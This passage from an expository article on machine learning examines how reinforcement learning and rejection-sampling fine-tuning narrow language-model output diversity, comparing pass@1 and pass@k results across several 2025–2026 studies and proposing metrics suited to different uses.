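In a search with a checker, extra attempts help if one of them succeeds where the others fail. Majority voting instead requires that the mistakes differ. Suppose two models are each right 40 percent of the time. The first has a 40 percent success rate on every problem and scatters its mistakes over many answers, so a vote among enough attempts is nearly always right. The second always gives the same answer to a given problem, so its vote is right on only 40 percent of problems. Neither result depends on how many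 correct strategies the models use.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO needs both successes and failures in each group of answers. With eight answers per problem, 99 percent of groups contain both when the success rate is 50 percent, but only 8 percent do when it is 99 percent. Such mixed groups are also rare when the success rate is near zero. Variety in strategy can help too, since Gurung and colleagues found that training on planned strategies made later reinforcement learning faster for one of their models. Further rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning depend more directly on this variety, because they can train only on strategies the model still samples.

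### Trained models that fall behind their starting point

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a checker. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition maths problems, drawing eight answers per problem at temperature 1.0 and always continuing from the latest weights. They then tested it at temperature 0.6, excluding the least likely tokens, on the training problems and on 821 new ones. All values are percentages:

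| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as accurate on new problems but solved about 43 fewer of them within 256 attempts each. The first 150 steps brought 15 of the 18 points gained in accuracy and lowered pass@256 by less than one point, while the next 300 steps added three points of accuracy and lowered pass@256 by more than four. The choice of algorithm mattered less. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 percent, and three of the six finished slightly above the original model.

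They found the same crossing in publicly released models for maths and programming, and in a model they trained to solve maths problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, while its base model solved those 19 and four more. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap, so reduced randomness in sampling did not fully explain the loss.

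When the filter was a checker, pass@k rose or stayed roughly level over a few rounds in the experiments described earlier, so the loop has not shown this loss so far. But those experiments used at most 96 attempts per problem, where the papers give a number, and the losses Yue and colleagues found grew with long training.

### Does pass@k reward guessing?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. A base model's high score at large k could therefore come partly from faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number, and losing such answers would be an improvement.

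*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each piece of reasoning several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with a version trained by DAPO and sometimes overtook it. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on Minerva.

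A similar argument applies to the loop. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning reaches the right result 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 10 percent. Then 79 percent of the accepted samples use sound reasoning. Training on them reduces the variety of faulty reasoning, which is a desirable form of narrowing. However, the checker can't filter out faulty reasoning that reaches the right result. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

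Guessing doesn't fully explain Yue and colleagues' result. They read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with success rates below 5 percent. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but checking them by hand avoids the bias that a language-model judge might have toward the trained model's fuller explanations. The crossing also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Together, the two studies suggest that large-k scores on short-answer tests exaggerate the loss, but that some of it is real.

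### Does longer training open new problems?

ProRL, a 2025 project that prolongs reinforcement learning, gives another reply to Yue and colleagues, arguing that the training they examined was too short and too specialised. The project started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, penalised departures from a reference model, and periodically reset that reference. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

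Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the released ProRL models on maths, code, science, factual questions and puzzles. The team, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task, and recorded which questions it solved at least once. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never had, and failed to solve 175 that the starting model had. If these differences were only rare successes appearing and disappearing by chance, gains and losses would be about equal.

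Some of ProRL's improvements were large. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for its starting model, although both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, it still led at the largest number of attempts tested. On AIME 2024, ProRL solved 83.3 percent of the problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 93.3 percent for its starting model. This loss deserves less weight, because random guessing would almost certainly produce the right answer to a problem in that many attempts.

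In the same study, Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. With 256 attempts per question, the model solved at least as many questions after supervised fine-tuning as before it on all six benchmarks, but fewer after DAPO on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored about five points higher than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt and almost twelve points lower with 256. This is encouraging for methods that train by cross-entropy, but the fine-tuning used solutions supplied with the dataset, whereas the rejection-sampling loop uses the model's own.

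Later studies also find that training can add solvable problems, usually a small number:

- Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including ProRL's second version, with the models they started from, using eight answers per problem at temperature 0.6. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases, contributed at most 2.1 points to average accuracy. On physics problems, ProRL's whole gain at its training length came from finishing more answers within the token limit.
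- *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that in a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.
- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) covers a 7-billion-parameter model that searches for information. Reinforcement learning added a net four problems when each search depended on the last, but made no difference to pure reasoning.
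- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* finds that some problems outside the base model's reach became solvable during training, even though overall pass@256 can fall.

The last kind of evidence needs a correction for luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all of its first 256 attempts 60 percent of the time, and then has a 40 percent chance of solving it in the next 256 without any training. Yang corrects for this by subtracting the reverse cases, and counting both gains and losses also works. By those standards, training mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, though it does enable the model to solve a few new ones.

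### Many users, one kind of answer

A model can answer each open-ended request well and still give different users less varied answers. Suppose 100 people each ask for the premise of a short story. If the model draws evenly on 50 premises, about 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs of people will have matching premises. If it draws on only five, about 990 pairs will match, but a user who sees only their own premise can't tell the difference.

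Skobelev and colleagues review several studies of this effect, all from 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations and preferences, were less varied in content. Anderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT users produced more ideas, in more detail, than users of another tool for creative work, but the ideas differed less from user to user.

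These studies tested finished products as writers used them, so they can't separate the effect of the loop from that of pre-training, other fine-tuning or the way people use suggestions. Skobelev and colleagues also cite work by Karouzos and colleagues (2026), in which the stage that reduced variety most was supervised fine-tuning for some model families and DPO for others.

Loss of viewpoints is a related concern. Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on seven surveys and found that the simulated respondents differed from one another less than real people do. Fine-tuning one of the models on 1,000 real records made its answers more realistic. This study doesn't isolate the effect of the loop either, but a judge could plausibly add to the loss of viewpoints. If 60 percent of readers prefer tragedy and 40 percent prefer comedy, a judge that learns one score per story will rank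 tragedy higher. Repeated best-of-n selection would then make nearly every story a tragedy, and the readers who prefer comedy would rarely get one.

Evaluations need to check the share of each viewpoint as well as variety. If people divide 80 to 20 on a question and a model divides 20 to 80, both have a collision probability of 0.68, yet the model misrepresents most people.

### A test by use

To decide whether narrowing matters, developers can ask how many answers anyone will draw to the same prompt, and what will happen to them.

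| Use | When narrowing is a cost | Metric to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer with a correct result | When the model settles on wrong answers or does worse on unfamiliar problems | pass@1 at the temperature users will get, on familiar and unfamiliar problems |
| Search with a checker | When problems drop out of reach | pass@k at the number of attempts users can afford, with a check of the reasoning if answers are short |
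| Search by majority vote | When the mistakes become alike | Accuracy of the winning answer |
| Further training | When success rates approach 0 or 1, or strategies disappear | Share of problems with both right and wrong answers; number of strategies among equal numbers of correct answers |
| Open-ended writing | When different users receive the same ideas or viewpoint | Collision probability of ideas or viewpoints for one prompt, and the share of each, compared with human answers |

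Unfamiliar problems belong in the first row because Wu, Li and Liu's school-maths models got worse at algebra. In the second row, the best model can depend on k, the number of answers users can check. Of the four versions of Qwen2.5-7B in Yue and colleagues' table, the one trained longest is best for new problems if users will take one answer, and the untrained one is best if they can check 256.

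Developers can give users the most accurate version of a model and keep an earlier, more varied version to generate data for the next round. Storing the earlier version costs little, whereas recovering a lost strategy may require new human answers.
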